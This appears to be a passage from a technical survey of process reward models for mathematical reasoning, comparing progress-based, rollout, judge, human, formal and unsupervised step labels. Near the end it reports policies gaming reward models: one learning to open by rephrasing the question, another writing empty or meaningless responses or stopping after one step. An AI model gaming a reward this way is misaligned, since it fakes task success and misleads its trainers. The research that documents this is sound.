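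A very weak prover is no better. It fails from nearly every step, so the values before and after a step are both close to 0, and so is the advantage. A very strong prover succeeds from nearly every step, which also leaves the advantage close to 0. Setlur and colleagues illustrate this with the equations 4*x* + 3*y* = 25 and 7*x* + 6*y* = 49, whose solution is *x* = 1, *y* = 7. One candidate step doubles the first equation and subtracts the second, which is sound. Another claims that the equations imply 10*x* + 9*y* = 25, which is false. The strong prover recovers from the false step by starting again, so it solves the problem from either step and both get an advantage of 0. A more limited prover uses the false equation, subtracts 7*x* + 6*y* = 49 from it and ends with *x* = 3, *y* = −1. It succeeds only from the sound step, so its advantages distinguish the two steps.

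The limited prover behaves much like the restricted solver discussed earlier, which has to build on the lines it is given. Progress under such a prover is close to a measure of correctness, though Setlur and colleagues were not trying to measure correctness.

Other limitations do harm that taking the difference in value does not remove. Two steps from the same prefix have the same earlier value subtracted, so their ranking does not change. Suppose steps A and B from the sum of fractions are alternative first steps. The completer succeeds 10% of the time from A, which is correct, and 90% from B, which is wrong, so B's advantage is higher by 0.8. If the policy being trained succeeds 95% of the time from A and 90% from B, the effective reward still favours B for any α above about 0.06.

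### Best-of-K provers

To get provers of graded strength, Setlur and colleagues use best-of-K policies, which sample K complete solutions from π and return the one that an ORM scores highest. If the ORM always recognises a right answer, the best-of-K policy succeeds from a step with probability

$$Q^{\text{BoK}}=1-(1-Q^{\pi})^{K}$$

As K grows, this approaches 1 from every step that π can finish at all. The table gives the result for a good and a bad step under a weak policy, and the gap between a good and a bad step under a stronger one, which succeeds from them 80% and 20% of the time. (The rates are illustrative.)

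| K | Weak policy, good step | Weak policy, bad step | Gap | Gap for the stronger policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.51 | 0.10 | 0.41 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 0.76 | 0.19 | 0.57 | 0.41 |
| 8 | 0.94 | 0.34 | 0.61 | 0.17 |
| 32 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.19 | under 0.01 |

For the weak policy the gap is widest at K = 6. For the stronger one, no K improves on a single attempt.

The average hard label follows the same formula, so Math-Shepherd's labels estimate the value of its completer's best-of-8 policy. The gap closes here for the same reason that extra rollouts made those labels worse.

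A best-of-K prover also ranks the steps from any one prefix exactly as π does, because its value rises whenever π's value rises. Setlur and colleagues computed its values from a model's predictions of $Q^{\pi}$, without running the prover. Using best-of-K does change how much weight different prefixes get. When success is rare, $Q^{\text{BoK}}$ is roughly $K$ times $Q^{\pi}$, so progress on hard problems counts for more. But best-of-K will still rarely finish a solution that π cannot finish.

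Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2025), in the conference version of *Rewarding Progress*, offer a theorem about what makes a good prover. With α = 1 and a small learning rate η, it puts the policy's improvement after one update at no less than a constant times

$$\eta\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\mathrm{Var}_{\pi}\big(A^{\mu}\big)+\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[A^{\mu}A^{\pi}\big]\Big]$$

The variance measures how sharply the prover distinguishes the steps that π might write, and the product measures how much the prover and π agree about those steps. Setlur and colleagues call a prover "complementary" if it distinguishes steps well without disagreeing too much with π, and a model weaker than π can meet this definition.

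The proof, in the appendix to the 2024 version, reverses a sign partway through, and the bound does not hold with a fixed constant. Suppose π chooses equally often between two first steps, and succeeds from them 0.1% and 0% of the time, while the prover succeeds 100% and 0% of the time. The prover's variance is 0.25. Yet a small update can raise π's accuracy by only around a thousandth of η, because π still fails almost every time after choosing the better step. Working directly from the update rule gives an improvement proportional to

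$$\eta\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\mathrm{Var}_{\pi}\big(A^{\pi}\big)+\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[A^{\pi}A^{\mu}\big]\Big]$$

where the outer average runs over the prefixes that π visits. The prover now matters only through the second term, which is large when its advantages are widely spread *and* agree with π's. The intuition of Setlur and colleagues mostly survives. But a prover can't make up for poor agreement by distinguishing steps more sharply, and if it disagrees with π, a wider spread makes matters worse.

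### Search and training with Gemma

Setlur and colleagues first tried the idea on a toy problem, in which a small network had to produce a hidden sequence of five tokens. They set the prover's strength with a single number, which was 5 for the untrained policy. Progress rewards helped only for provers between 8 and 15. Outside that range, the advantages were close to 0 almost everywhere. With a prover at 10, the policy learned the task about ten times faster than with outcome rewards alone.

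For the main experiments they fine-tuned Google's Gemma models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters on MATH, and trained each PAV from the 9B model. Beam search with a best-of-4 prover was 8 to 10 percentage points more accurate than an ORM choosing among complete solutions. It also needed less computation to match the accuracy the ORM reached with 128 solutions, though the reported reductions differ. The conference version's chart shows 5, 2 and 1.5 times less computation for the 2B, 9B and 27B models, in line with the abstract, but its text gives 10, 10 and 5 times.

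With the 2B model as the policy, K = 4 beat 2, 8, 16 and 32 at every beam size. Setlur and colleagues then used the best-of-4 versions of the three models as provers for one another. The 2B policy did best with the 9B prover, and the 9B policy did best with the 27B prover. Surprisingly, the 27B policy also did best with the 9B prover rather than its own best-of-4 version.

They suggest that the weaker model gives a complementary signal. This is plausible, since a best-of-4 version of the 27B model ranks steps the same way the 27B model does, while the 9B model may rank them differently. Another possible explanation is that every PAV was a 9B model, which may be better at predicting when another 9B model will succeed than when a 27B model will. However, the 9B policy did better with the 27B prover, which counts somewhat against this explanation.

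Part of the gain from PAVs probably comes from correcting errors in the learned value rather than from exploration. On the 9B model's solutions, the effective reward predicted the final outcome better than the learned value did, especially in the early steps. This could not happen if the learned values were exact, because $Q^{\pi}$ is by definition the chance of success from a given prefix, and no other score can predict the outcome better.

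In reinforcement learning, training with PAVs made the 2B model 11 points more accurate than a version fine-tuned on its own correct solutions, and the 9B model 15 points more accurate. Both scored more than 7 points higher than models trained with outcome rewards only, and the 2B model reached the outcome-trained model's accuracy in about a sixth of the training iterations. The PAV-trained models also solved some problems that the original models had failed to solve in 256 attempts.

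The fine-tuned 2B model was the better prover for both policies. The 2B policy was nearly the same model as this prover when training began, and a policy should gain nothing from its own advantages, but the two soon diverged. Setlur and colleagues report that the policy overtook the prover within a few updates and kept improving with the same fixed PAV. Less noisy credit for individual steps may also have helped. The researchers were not able to test a prover updated along with the policy.

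These results are good evidence for Setlur and colleagues' claim that progress is a useful reward for getting answers right. The researchers did not check whether the steps that earned high rewards were correct.

### More prefixes or more rollouts

An advantage is the difference between two estimated values, so it is noisier than either. With 20 rollouts from each prefix and values near 0.5, each soft label has a standard error of 0.11, and their difference has a standard error of 0.16. Many steps change the value by far less than 0.16. Reducing the standard error of the difference to 0.05 would take about 200 rollouts per prefix. Setlur and colleagues reduce the noise by training a model to predict values and subtracting its predictions, which averages the noise over many similar prefixes.

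With a fixed sampling budget, a developer can sample more complete solutions, which supply new prefixes to label, or run more rollouts from each prefix, which makes its label more precise. Setlur and colleagues varied this ratio for the 9B model and found that more solutions gave the better PAV on a small budget, while more rollouts per prefix did so on a large one. One possible explanation is that a PAV first needs training data with a reasonable variety of steps, after which noisy labels become the main obstacle.

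They also got better results by choosing solutions deliberately than by sampling them at random, particularly when they had few solutions. They looked for prefixes with high values, took wrong solutions that continued from those prefixes, and located the "first pit", the first step from which no rollout succeeded. The final datasets contain every prefix up to that step, with 20 rollouts each. Each policy has over 300,000 prefixes, or about six million rollouts. As in OmegaPRM, the search also stops at correct steps from which the model cannot complete the solution.

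### What the sum of advantages preserves

A reward can speed up training and still lead to the wrong policy. Jia and colleagues prove that advantages are safe in this respect if the learner maximises their total. When a solution's advantages are added up, each value appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, except for the first and last:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}A^{\mu}_t=R-V^{\mu}(x)$$

$R$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. $V^{\mu}(x)$ is μ's success rate from the problem alone, so it is the same for every solution to the problem. A policy that maximises its total advantage therefore maximises its accuracy, whichever model serves as μ.

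There is no such guarantee for values. Jia and colleagues construct a counterexample with two decisions. In a mathematical version, a solver chooses between two methods and then decides how to continue. The first method always works with the right continuation, but μ always picks the wrong one. The second method succeeds two-thirds of the time with its best continuation and half the time with μ's. On its own, μ chooses the first method, so its overall success rate is 0.

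| Method, with its best continuation | True success rate | Sum of values | Sum of advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 |
| Second | 2/3 | 1/2 + 2/3 = 7/6 | 1/2 + 1/6 = 2/3 |

A learner that adds up μ's values chooses the second method and loses a third of its possible accuracy. The sum counts the second method's prospects twice, once when the solver chooses it and again when the solver continues. Setlur and colleagues saw a version of this failure in practice when they used the prover's values as rewards and the policy learned to begin every solution by rephrasing the question.

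The example also shows that the guarantee does not cover PAVs as Setlur and colleagues use them. Their effective reward credits each step with only its own advantage, not those of later steps. That advantage is 0 for the first method and 1/2 for the second. Once π has learned the best continuation of each, the effective rewards are 1 for the first method and 2/3 + α/2 for the second, so the second scores higher whenever α is above 2/3. In their reinforcement learning runs, they set α to 5 for the 2B policy and 3 for the 9B policy.

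Counting the later advantages would restore the guarantee, but the sum would then reduce to the outcome minus a constant for each prefix, so the average update would be the same as in training on outcomes. A prover can therefore add information only in a way that also lets its blind spots change which policy scores highest. With a small α, or a prover that seldom disagrees with π, the risk may be worth taking, and the Gemma results suggest that it often is.

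Jia and colleagues also allow for errors in the learned advantages. Let ε be the mean *squared* error of the learned reward over some distribution ν of prefixes and steps, and let the trained policy come within $\varepsilon_{\text{alg}}$ of the best possible score under that reward. Over $H$ steps, the policy's shortfall in true reward is then at most

$$2H\sqrt{C_{\text{sa}}(\nu)\,\varepsilon}+\varepsilon_{\text{alg}}$$

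The square root has to cover both ε and the coverage coefficient $C_{\text{sa}}(\nu)$, because the proof starts from a squared error. With five steps, a coefficient of 4 and a typical error of one percentage point (ε = 0.0001), the first term is 0.2. If the root covered only the coefficient, the term would be 0.002, which is a hundred times too small.

### Outcome data and coverage in text

The main theorem in the same paper goes further and questions whether anyone needs step labels at all. Jia and colleagues consider a dataset of complete trajectories, each with only its total reward. They fit a reward for every step so that the sums match the recorded totals, then pass the fitted rewards to any algorithm that expects them. With $n$ trajectories of $H$ steps and a finite set $\mathcal{R}$ of candidate reward functions, the error in the estimated performance of a policy π is, with probability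 at least $1-\delta$, at most on the order of

$$H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C_{\text{sa}}\,\log(|\mathcal{R}|/\delta)}{n}}$$

Learning from true step rewards depends on coverage in the same way. By this measure, outcome data are worse by at most a polynomial factor in the number of steps.

It is surprising that this works, because errors in the fitted rewards can cancel. A reward that is 0.3 too high early in a trajectory and 0.3 too low later still gives the right total. A new policy might combine the first half of one trajectory with the second half of another, and the errors would no longer cancel. The proof rules this out for states that appear often in the data. If many paths lead into such a state and many lead out, the summed error before the state must be nearly the same on every path into it, or some of the totals would be wrong.

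In text, however, two paths that diverge never reach the same state again, because each prefix contains its whole history. State-action coverage is therefore as demanding as trajectory coverage. The theorem still holds, but its coefficient can be as large as the trajectory-coverage coefficient it was meant to avoid, such as the 77,000 in the earlier example with five unlikely moves.

The bound for learned advantages is even more demanding, because ν must cover every policy, not just one. Suppose a solver has ten possible next steps at each of eight points, which makes 100 million complete solutions. For each solution, some policy always writes it, but ν has to divide its probability among them all, so the coefficient is at least in the tens of millions. A developer would have to hope that the verifier generalises to prefixes it hasn't seen, which the theorem doesn't guarantee.

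Jia and colleagues also use "process supervision" to mean step rewards that add up to the outcome. Human judgments of each step's correctness need not do so. The face-mask solution, for example, has a perfect outcome and a false step. So even with perfect coverage, the theorem would not imply that final answers can teach a model which steps are correct.

### Relative labels in StepWiser and GenPRM

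Some later work uses progress to label steps as good or bad for a PRM, which returns to the goal of finding mistakes. *StepWiser* (Xiong, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) compares three labeling rules on the same rollouts, 16 from each step. The first is the usual hard label. The second accepts a step if its effective reward, computed with a best-of-4 prover, is above 0. The third accepts a step if the success rate after it, divided by the rate before it, exceeds a threshold of 0.7 or 0.8. These rules give each step a yes or no, unlike Li and Li's ranking loss, which also relies on comparisons within a solution.

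Xiong and colleagues object that the hard label treats a step that raises the success rate from 10% to 50% the same as one that lowers it from 60% to 55%, but their own rules also accept both steps. The relative rules do reject a step that lowers the success rate sharply without taking it to 0. With the settings for their 7B model, the effective-reward rule rejects a step that lowers the success rate from 60% to below about 24%. In the notebook problem, a ratio threshold of 0.8 accepts step 2 (0.86) and rejects step 3 (0.33), correctly placing the error at step 3.

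The table gives their average scores on ProcessBench. Each score is for a model trained either as a plain classifier or as a judge that learns through reinforcement learning to reason about a step before giving a verdict.

| Model | Hard label | Effective reward | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B classifier | 27.2 | 29.2 | 24.1 |
| 1.5B reasoning judge | 36.1 | 34.8 | 36.2 |
| 7B classifier | 38.9 | 39.7 | 35.7 |
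| 7B reasoning judge | 53.8 | 61.9 | 60.5 |

The table doesn't support Xiong and colleagues' conclusion that relative labels are consistently better. The ratio rule gave the worst classifier at both sizes, and the effective-reward rule gave the worst 1.5B judge. The benefit is large only for the 7B judge. Teaching the 7B model to reason about each step made a bigger difference, 15 to 25 points with the same labels. The judge is instructed to look for explicit errors, so a capable one can use its own knowledge of mathematics where the labels are misleading.

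Relative labels helped more consistently when Xiong and colleagues used the judges to guide a solver, discarding steps the judges rejected and trying again. With the 7B judge, average accuracy on two sets of problems was 61.9% for hard labels, 63.2% for the effective-reward rule and 63.3% for the ratio. Without a judge, it was 57.4%.

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *GenPRM*, use the ratio rule with more rollouts, 32 to 128 per step depending on the problem's difficulty. Hard labels gave a ProcessBench score of 73.2. Requiring a ratio of at least 0.8 gave 75.2, and requiring at least 0.5 gave 73.5. Requiring that a step not lower the success rate at all gave 72.3, which is worse than hard labels. The best rule based on a difference, which accepts a step unless the success rate falls by more than 50 points, gave 74.3.

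The strictest rule does badly because the measured success rates are noisy. If a harmless step leaves the true success rate at 50%, the rate measured from 64 rollouts before and after it still falls 46% of the time, and a rule that allows no fall would then reject the step. A ratio threshold of 0.8 rejects it only about 10% of the time. With 16 rollouts, as in StepWiser, the same threshold rejects it 28% of the time, which may be why the ratio rule did less well there.

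Zhao and colleagues' comparison probably understates the differences between the rules, because they kept only solutions on which a language model's verdicts matched the rollout labels at every step. This filter removed about 51% of the candidates, including many that a poor rule would have mislabelled. Reasoning mattered more than the choice of rule, as in StepWiser. A model trained on the same data without written reasoning or code checks scored 60.0.

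Neither form of relative label removes the errors caused by the completer. A wrong step like B still passes, as it does with the ratio that Wei Sun and colleagues use, because the completer usually repairs it. All of these rules also reject the remainder argument in the notebook problem, which is valid, because the weak completer never finished it and the success rate fell from 88% to 0.

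## Rollout, judge and human labels compared by the Qwen team

Relative labeling changes how rollouts are converted into step labels, but those labels still depend on the completer. In January 2025, Zhang and colleagues compared rollout labels with labels from two sources that need no completer: a language model that judges each step, and human annotators.

The Qwen team had first tried to build a PRM the usual way. They collected about 500,000 problems with known answers, sampled six to eight solutions to each from Qwen's mathematical models, and ran eight rollouts from every step. A 7B PRM trained on these labels scored 40.2 on ProcessBench, whether the labels were hard or soft. The same model scored 56.5 when trained on PRM800K's human labels. None of the PRMs beat a majority vote at choosing among eight solutions.

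### The same solutions with two sets of labels

For the main comparison, the team labelled 860,000 solutions by Qwen2-Math-Instruct twice. They first used rollouts by a newer model, Qwen2.5-Math-Instruct, and then a judge, the general-purpose Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, instructed to check each paragraph in turn and stop at the first error. The team also used Math-Shepherd's 440,000 solutions and 264,000 human-labelled samples from PRM800K, and trained the same 7B model on each dataset. The table gives F1 on the four parts of ProcessBench, their average, and average best-of-8 accuracy on seven other sets of problems.

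| Labels | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH | Average F1 | Best-of-8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts (Math-Shepherd) | 62.5 | 31.6 | 13.7 | 7.7 | 28.9 | 64.3 |
| Rollouts (Qwen) | 74.0 | 47.3 | 19.4 | 19.8 | 40.1 | 65.9 |
| 72B judge | 60.9 | 49.5 | 39.4 | 36.1 | 46.5 | 65.3 |
| Human (PRM800K) | 68.2 | 62.6 | 50.7 | 44.3 | 56.5 | 64.9 |

Qwen's comparison of rollout and judge labels is the cleanest, because only the labels differ. PRM800K also differs in its problems and generator. But its problems all come from MATH, so familiarity with olympiad problems does not explain its lead on them.

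Qwen's rollout labels score 5.8 points higher than the human labels on GSM8K, but 15.3 points lower on MATH, 31.3 lower on OlympiadBench and 24.5 lower on Omni-MATH. The judge's labels score 7 to 13 points lower than the human labels on all four benchmarks, so harder problems hurt the rollout labels in particular.

False alarms account for much of the poor performance of the PRM trained on Qwen's rollouts. It passed 91.2% of the fully correct solutions on GSM8K but only 41.3% on OlympiadBench, where the judge-trained PRM passed 97.1% and the human-trained one 87.3%. Labels that measure value would have this effect, since a completer often fails to finish an olympiad problem from a valid step. False alarms also lower the PRM's score for locating real errors, because flagging step 2 counts as a miss if the error is at step 5. On OlympiadBench, this PRM located the first error in 12.7% of the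 solutions that had one.

The PRM trained on Math-Shepherd's data had the opposite fault. On Omni-MATH it passed 95.0% of the correct solutions but located only 4.0% of the errors. Its training solutions came from weaker models, so perhaps it rates almost anything from a newer model as correct.

Zhang and colleagues take the rise from 28.9 to 40.1 between the two rollout datasets as a sign that more data helps, but the datasets also differ in their generators and completers. The team's first attempt used at least three million solutions and scored 40.2, so extra rollout data seems to have stopped helping well before that size.

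### Right answers from flawed solutions

On Best-of-8, the last three rows of the table rank in the reverse order, with Qwen's rollouts first and human labels last. Rollouts lead human labels by only one point, and two-thirds of that lead comes from Minerva Math, a set of 272 science problems on which the rollout-trained PRM chose 13 more correct answers. All four PRMs also did worse than a majority vote (66.2%).

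Still, there is good reason to expect the two tests to conflict. Best-of-N gives full credit for a right answer reached through a flawed step, and ProcessBench's annotations had shown that such solutions become common as problems get harder. Zhang and colleagues found the same trend when they checked right-answer solutions by Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, the generator in their best-of-8 tests.

Suppose two of eight solutions have the right answer, and each of those two has a 50% chance of containing an error in its reasoning. A reward model that perfectly predicts final answers always chooses one of the two. A perfect step checker does so only when at least one of them is free of errors. If the errors are independent, both solutions contain one 25% of the time. All eight solutions are then flawed, and step correctness no longer separates the two with right answers from the rest. If the checker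 then picks at random, its accuracy is 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25, or 81%. On best-of-8, the perfect checker would therefore score 19 points below a model that ignores the reasoning.

Zhang and colleagues tested PRMs on the 521 ProcessBench solutions that have a right answer but a wrong step. The PRM trained on Math-Shepherd's data located the error in 3.8% of them, and the one trained on PRM800K in 38.2%. These figures weight the benchmark's four parts equally, although GSM8K contributes only seven solutions. Weighting every solution equally gives about 4% and 33%, so the contrast hardly changes.

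Among the PRMs trained on Qwen's rollouts, the judge's labels and human labels, the ranking on these solutions was the reverse of the best-of-8 ranking. Zhang and colleagues conclude that tolerating flawed solutions inflates a PRM's best-of-N score. That is plausible, but tolerance alone isn't enough for a high score, because the PRM trained on Math-Shepherd's data was the most tolerant of all and came last in best-of-8.

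Zheng and colleagues see a wider problem in these flawed successes. Reinforcement learning that checks only the final answer rewards them too.

### The final step and the whole solution

Best-of-N either multiplies a solution's step scores or takes the lowest, so a single low score can cause the solution to be rejected. Zhang and colleagues therefore looked at where the lowest score falls. For four published PRMs, including Math-Shepherd's, it fell on the final step in more than 40% of solutions. If every step were equally likely to score lowest, the figure for a nine-step solution would be 11%. The final step usually states the answer, so these PRMs were largely scoring answers.

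The team attributes this pattern to developers tuning their PRMs for best-of-N until the PRMs behaved like ORMs. Rollout labels could produce the same pattern without any tuning, because a solution's value is close to zero once it has stated a wrong answer. In the notebook problem, for example, the error is in step 3, but the last step has the lowest soft label.

The right way to combine scores depends on what they estimate. If each is the probability that a step is correct given that the earlier ones are, multiplying makes sense:

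$$\Pr(\text{all steps correct})=\prod_{t=1}^{T}\Pr(s_t\text{ correct}\mid s_{1:t-1}\text{ correct})$$

Multiplying values counts the same prospects repeatedly, because each value is already a forecast of the final result. The forecast after the last step takes the whole solution into account.

Suppose a solution to the sum of fractions includes step A, from which the completer seldom succeeds, but ends correctly. A PRM that has learned values might score its three steps 0.1, 0.95 and 0.95, and score the steps of a wrong solution 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3. Choosing the solution with the higher product (0.09 against 0.22) or the higher minimum (0.1 against 0.3) selects the wrong one, while choosing by the last score (0.95 against 0.3) selects the correct one. Zhang and colleagues therefore recommend the last score for rollout-trained PRMs, but note that this use departs from a PRM's original purpose.

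Their results support the recommendation only in part. For the PRM trained on Math-Shepherd's data, the last score gave 65.4% in best-of-8, the product 64.3% and the minimum 64.9%. The PRM trained on PRM800K did better with the minimum (65.6%) than with the last score (64.7%), as expected. But Math-Shepherd's released PRM did best with the minimum, and two other PRMs trained by its method did best with the product. When a 72B model wrote the solutions, the last score lost its advantage even for the first PRM. There is still no standard choice among the three. In June 2026, *The Weakest Link Tells It All* used the product for PRMs trained on Math-Shepherd's labels and the minimum for OmegaPRM.

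### How many successes should count as correct

Zhang and colleagues also varied the number of successful rollouts, from one to seven out of eight, that a step needs to count as correct, using three million solutions. Both best-of-8 accuracy and ProcessBench F1 fell as the requirement rose, so the ordinary hard label, which requires only one success, performed best. Li, Huang and colleagues later found the same ranking on problems with images.

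A stricter rule removes false positives but also rejects more correct steps. If the completer reaches the right answer from a correct step half the time, the step is rejected in 0.4% of cases when the rule requires one success and in 64% when it requires five. Because most steps before the first error are correct, the added rejections can easily outweigh the false positives removed.

False alarms also lower ProcessBench scores sharply. If a PRM wrongly rejects 5% of correct steps and its errors are independent, it will reject at least one correct step in 34% of solutions with eight correct steps. Each of those solutions counts as a failure, however well the PRM recognises real errors.

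Hard and soft labels performed about equally on the full three million solutions. After the team removed about half of the solutions with the filter described below, hard labels did much better than soft labels on both tests. OmegaPRM's developers had found soft labels better, but they hadn't filtered their data against a second source of labels.

Zhang and colleagues argue that a step is either correct or not, so labelling a correct step with a number below 1 blurs the distinction the PRM has to learn. This is clearer after filtering, which keeps a solution if the judge agrees with its hard labels. If one of eight rollouts from a correct step in such a solution succeeds, the step has a judge-confirmed hard label of 1 but a soft label of 0.125, which still reflects how hard the rest of the problem was for the completer.

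### Consensus filtering

The team's filter, called consensus filtering, compares where the rollouts and the judge place the first error in each solution. It keeps the solution only if both place it at the same step or neither finds an error. The filter kept about 40% of the 860,000 solutions. A PRM trained on them did far better on ProcessBench than one trained on all the rollout labels, and about as well as one trained on all the judge's labels. Best-of-8 accuracy hardly changed. At this scale, then, the rollouts let the team use less data but didn't improve on the judge.

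The team's released PRMs, trained on filtered data with hard labels, did much better. The 7B version scored 73.5 on ProcessBench. Its judge, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, scores 61.2 when it checks the solutions itself, and the PRM trained on that judge's unfiltered labels scored 46.5. It is not clear how much of the improvement from 46.5 to 73.5 comes from filtering and how much from a larger and more varied set of solutions. In September 2026, *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* still found Qwen's PRM the strongest overall in its ProcessBench comparison, although the paper's own method did better on MATH.

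The 7B PRM also had the highest best-of-8 average of any PRM its size, 67.6% compared with 66.2% for majority voting. Learning to find errors therefore needn't make a PRM worse at choosing answers. When a 72B model wrote the solutions, the 7B PRM no longer had an advantage, averaging 69.9% compared with 70.2% for voting.

#### What the filter throws away

The filter may discard solutions that contain steps like A and B from the sum of fractions. Step A is correct, but often all eight rollouts from it fail. If the judge labels the step correct, it disagrees with the rollouts and the filter discards the solution. Step B is wrong, but the completer almost always corrects it in at least one rollout, so the rollouts place the error at a later step or find none. If the judge marks step B as wrong, the two disagree and the filter discards this solution too.

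In both cases the filter removes the example along with its bad label. The PRM therefore trains on fewer valid steps from which the completer can't finish the solution, and fewer errors that the completer repairs. These are the steps it most needs to learn to judge, and it has to generalise to them from easier cases.

Longer solutions are also less likely to be kept, because they have more steps on which the judge and the rollouts can disagree. If the two had a 90% chance of agreeing on each step, independently of the other steps, they would agree on every step in 66% of four-step solutions but only 21% of fifteen-step ones. Hard problems tend to have long solutions, so the remaining 40% is probably easier than the original data.

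#### Errors the judge and the completer share

Filtering for agreement can't remove a mistake that both sources make, so a filter that keeps more solutions may leave less accurate labels. Suppose each source places the first error correctly in 70% of solutions. If their mistakes are independent, and they make the same mistake in a third of the cases where both are wrong, the filter keeps 52% of the solutions, and 94% of those have correct labels. If instead they share half of their mistakes and are otherwise never wrong on the same solution, the filter keeps 70%, but only 79% of those have correct labels.

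The judge's errors may be partly independent of the completer's, because the judge only has to read a step, not continue from it. It can therefore accept a valid step even when the rest of the solution is hard to complete. But both models belong to the Qwen2.5 family, and one kind of shared error seems likely. When a solution contains a subtle flaw and still reaches the right answer, rollouts from the flawed step will often succeed too. On Omni-MATH, the judge locates the first error in only 36.6% of the solutions that have one. If it misses the flaw, both sources label every step correct, and the filter keeps the solution as an example of correct reasoning.

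The released PRMs remain weakest on flawed solutions with right answers. On ProcessBench, the 7B version located the error in 53.9% of these solutions and the 72B version in 58.1%, a large improvement on 3.8%. The PRM did not simply copy its judge's mistakes, because it located 55.2% of all first errors on Omni-MATH, compared with the judge's 36.6%. The shared errors may explain some of the remaining failures, though the flaws may also be hard to see.

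### Labels from formal verification

A theorem prover can check a step without completing the solution or relying on a judge's opinion. In *Efficient PRM Training Data Synthesis via Formal Verification*, Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used this method to build FoVer-40K, a dataset of 40,000 labelled steps, half from logic puzzles and half from formal proofs about GSM8K-level word problems. The automated solver Z3 checked the logic, and the proof assistant Isabelle checked the proofs.

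To test whether a conclusion follows from its premises, the solver combines the premises with the negation of the conclusion and looks for a way to make them all true. If none exists, the step is valid. In one of their examples, the facts are *A*, *A* → *B* and *B* → *C*, and the goal is to prove *C*. A solution correctly derives *B*, then derives *C* from *B* and *A* → *B*. The conclusion is true, but the step cites the wrong rule. The solver rejects the step because *B* and *A* → *B* can both be true while *C* is false. Rollouts would label the step correct because the solution has already reached the right answer.

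These labels measure correctness directly, so no completer can bias them, and they need one model call per solution instead of eight per step. Training on them also improved PRMs on ordinary written mathematics. Kamoi and colleagues report ProcessBench results as AUROC, the chance that a PRM scores a random correct step above a random wrong one. The average rose from 67.4% to 77.3% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 75.9% to 85.8% for Qwen 2.5 7B. These figures can't be compared with F1 scores, because F1 requires a threshold and the exact position of the error.

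The PRMs improved less at choosing among seven solutions. Average accuracy on four mathematical benchmarks rose from 53.0% to 54.7% with the Llama PRM and from 64.8% to 66.2% with the Qwen PRM. On MATH, the Llama PRM got slightly worse.

The method covers only reasoning that a model can write in a formal language, and the word problems are easy. To keep the checking simple, Kamoi and colleagues left out logic solutions that make temporary assumptions, so the logic data has no proofs by contradiction. Rollout labeling could include these proofs, but it would mark them as wrong if the completer never finished them.

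The prover also checks a language model's formal translation of each word problem, not the original problem, and the filter for bad translations checks only syntax. One published example calculates a person's age in 2010 by adding "2010 − 2022 + 2005" years to their current age. Isabelle accepts the step that substitutes this expression because it follows from the stated premises, although the premises no longer describe a sensible problem.

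Strict labels can also make a PRM too strict. In one MATH solution where the goal is to find an integer, the step 4.2 < *x* < 5.44 rounds 5.444… to two decimal places. The rounding doesn't affect the answer, but the PRM's score for the step fell from 1.00 before training to 0.68 after.

### Labels from a model's own probabilities

*Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (May 2026) uses neither an answer key nor step labels. The method writes a plus or minus sign after each step of a solution and reads off how probable a language model finds each sign. For a solution whose first error is supposedly at step $j$, the score is

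$$S(j)=\log p_j^{-}+\sum_{t<j}\log p_t^{+}$$

where $p_t^{+}$ and $p_t^{-}$ are the probabilities of a plus and a minus after step $t$. If the model gave the four steps of the notebook solution plus signs with probabilities 0.9, 0.8, 0.4 and 0.3, an error at step 3 would have probability 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.43. An error at step 4 would have 0.20, and no error at all 0.09. (These probabilities are illustrative.)

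The method scores about thirteen solutions together, so that the marks on earlier ones serve as examples for later ones. It then trains a PRM to propose error positions that score highly. With Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, the PRM reached F1 scores of 58.3 on GSM8K, 52.6 on MATH, 42.7 on OlympiadBench and 39.8 on Omni-MATH. Scoring one solution at a time with the same model's probabilities gave 49.8, 42.8, 29.4 and 26.6. The PRM's average of 48.4 is above the 40.1 that Zhang and colleagues got from rollouts and below their 56.5 from human labels, though their PRMs used a smaller model specialised in mathematics.

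This method doesn't use a completer, so a step isn't marked down just because the rest of the problem is hard. But the labels depend on what the model judges plausible. If it wrongly labels the remainder argument in the notebook problem as a mistake, there is no answer key or successful rollout to correct it. Scoring solutions together can even reward a pattern unrelated to mathematics. The joint score rose when every solution in a batch had the same mark, either an error at step 1 or no error anywhere, so the researchers added a penalty for batches in which more than about three-quarters of the marks were of these two kinds.

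This PRM's best-of-8 score averaged 60.1% on three benchmarks, about the same as nine PRMs trained in other ways, which averaged between 60.0% and 60.8%. Math-Shepherd's released PRM scored 60.4% and Qwen's filtered PRM scored 60.6%, although Zhang and colleagues had measured ProcessBench F1 scores of 31.5 for the first and 73.5 for the second.

*Unsupervised Process Reward Models* concludes that a PRM can be useful without locating errors precisely. That seems right for choosing among eight answers from a capable model. But the same figures mean that a developer could run this test without noticing that a PRM misses most errors.

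The unsupervised PRM was also a more robust reward for reinforcement learning than a PRM with the same architecture trained on PRM800K's human labels. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, training on the human-labelled PRM's scores collapsed within 50 iterations, while training on the unsupervised PRM's scores ran to the end. A different model, Qwen2.5-7B, eventually exploited both PRMs, learning to write empty or meaningless responses for the first and to stop after one step for the second. So accurate labels don't by themselves make a PRM hard to exploit.

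### Judges that vote

Having a judge check each step several times and taking the majority vote should reduce its random mistakes. *ScalePRM* (Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues, 2025) did this with Qwen3-32B, which checked eight solutions to each of 8,000 problems sixteen times. A 14B PRM trained on the resulting labels scored 67.5 on ProcessBench, compared with 63.9 for a PRM trained on single checks. This is higher than the human-trained PRM in the Qwen comparison, but the ScalePRM model is twice as large and its judge is newer. Qwen's filtered 7B PRM scored higher still, at 73.5.

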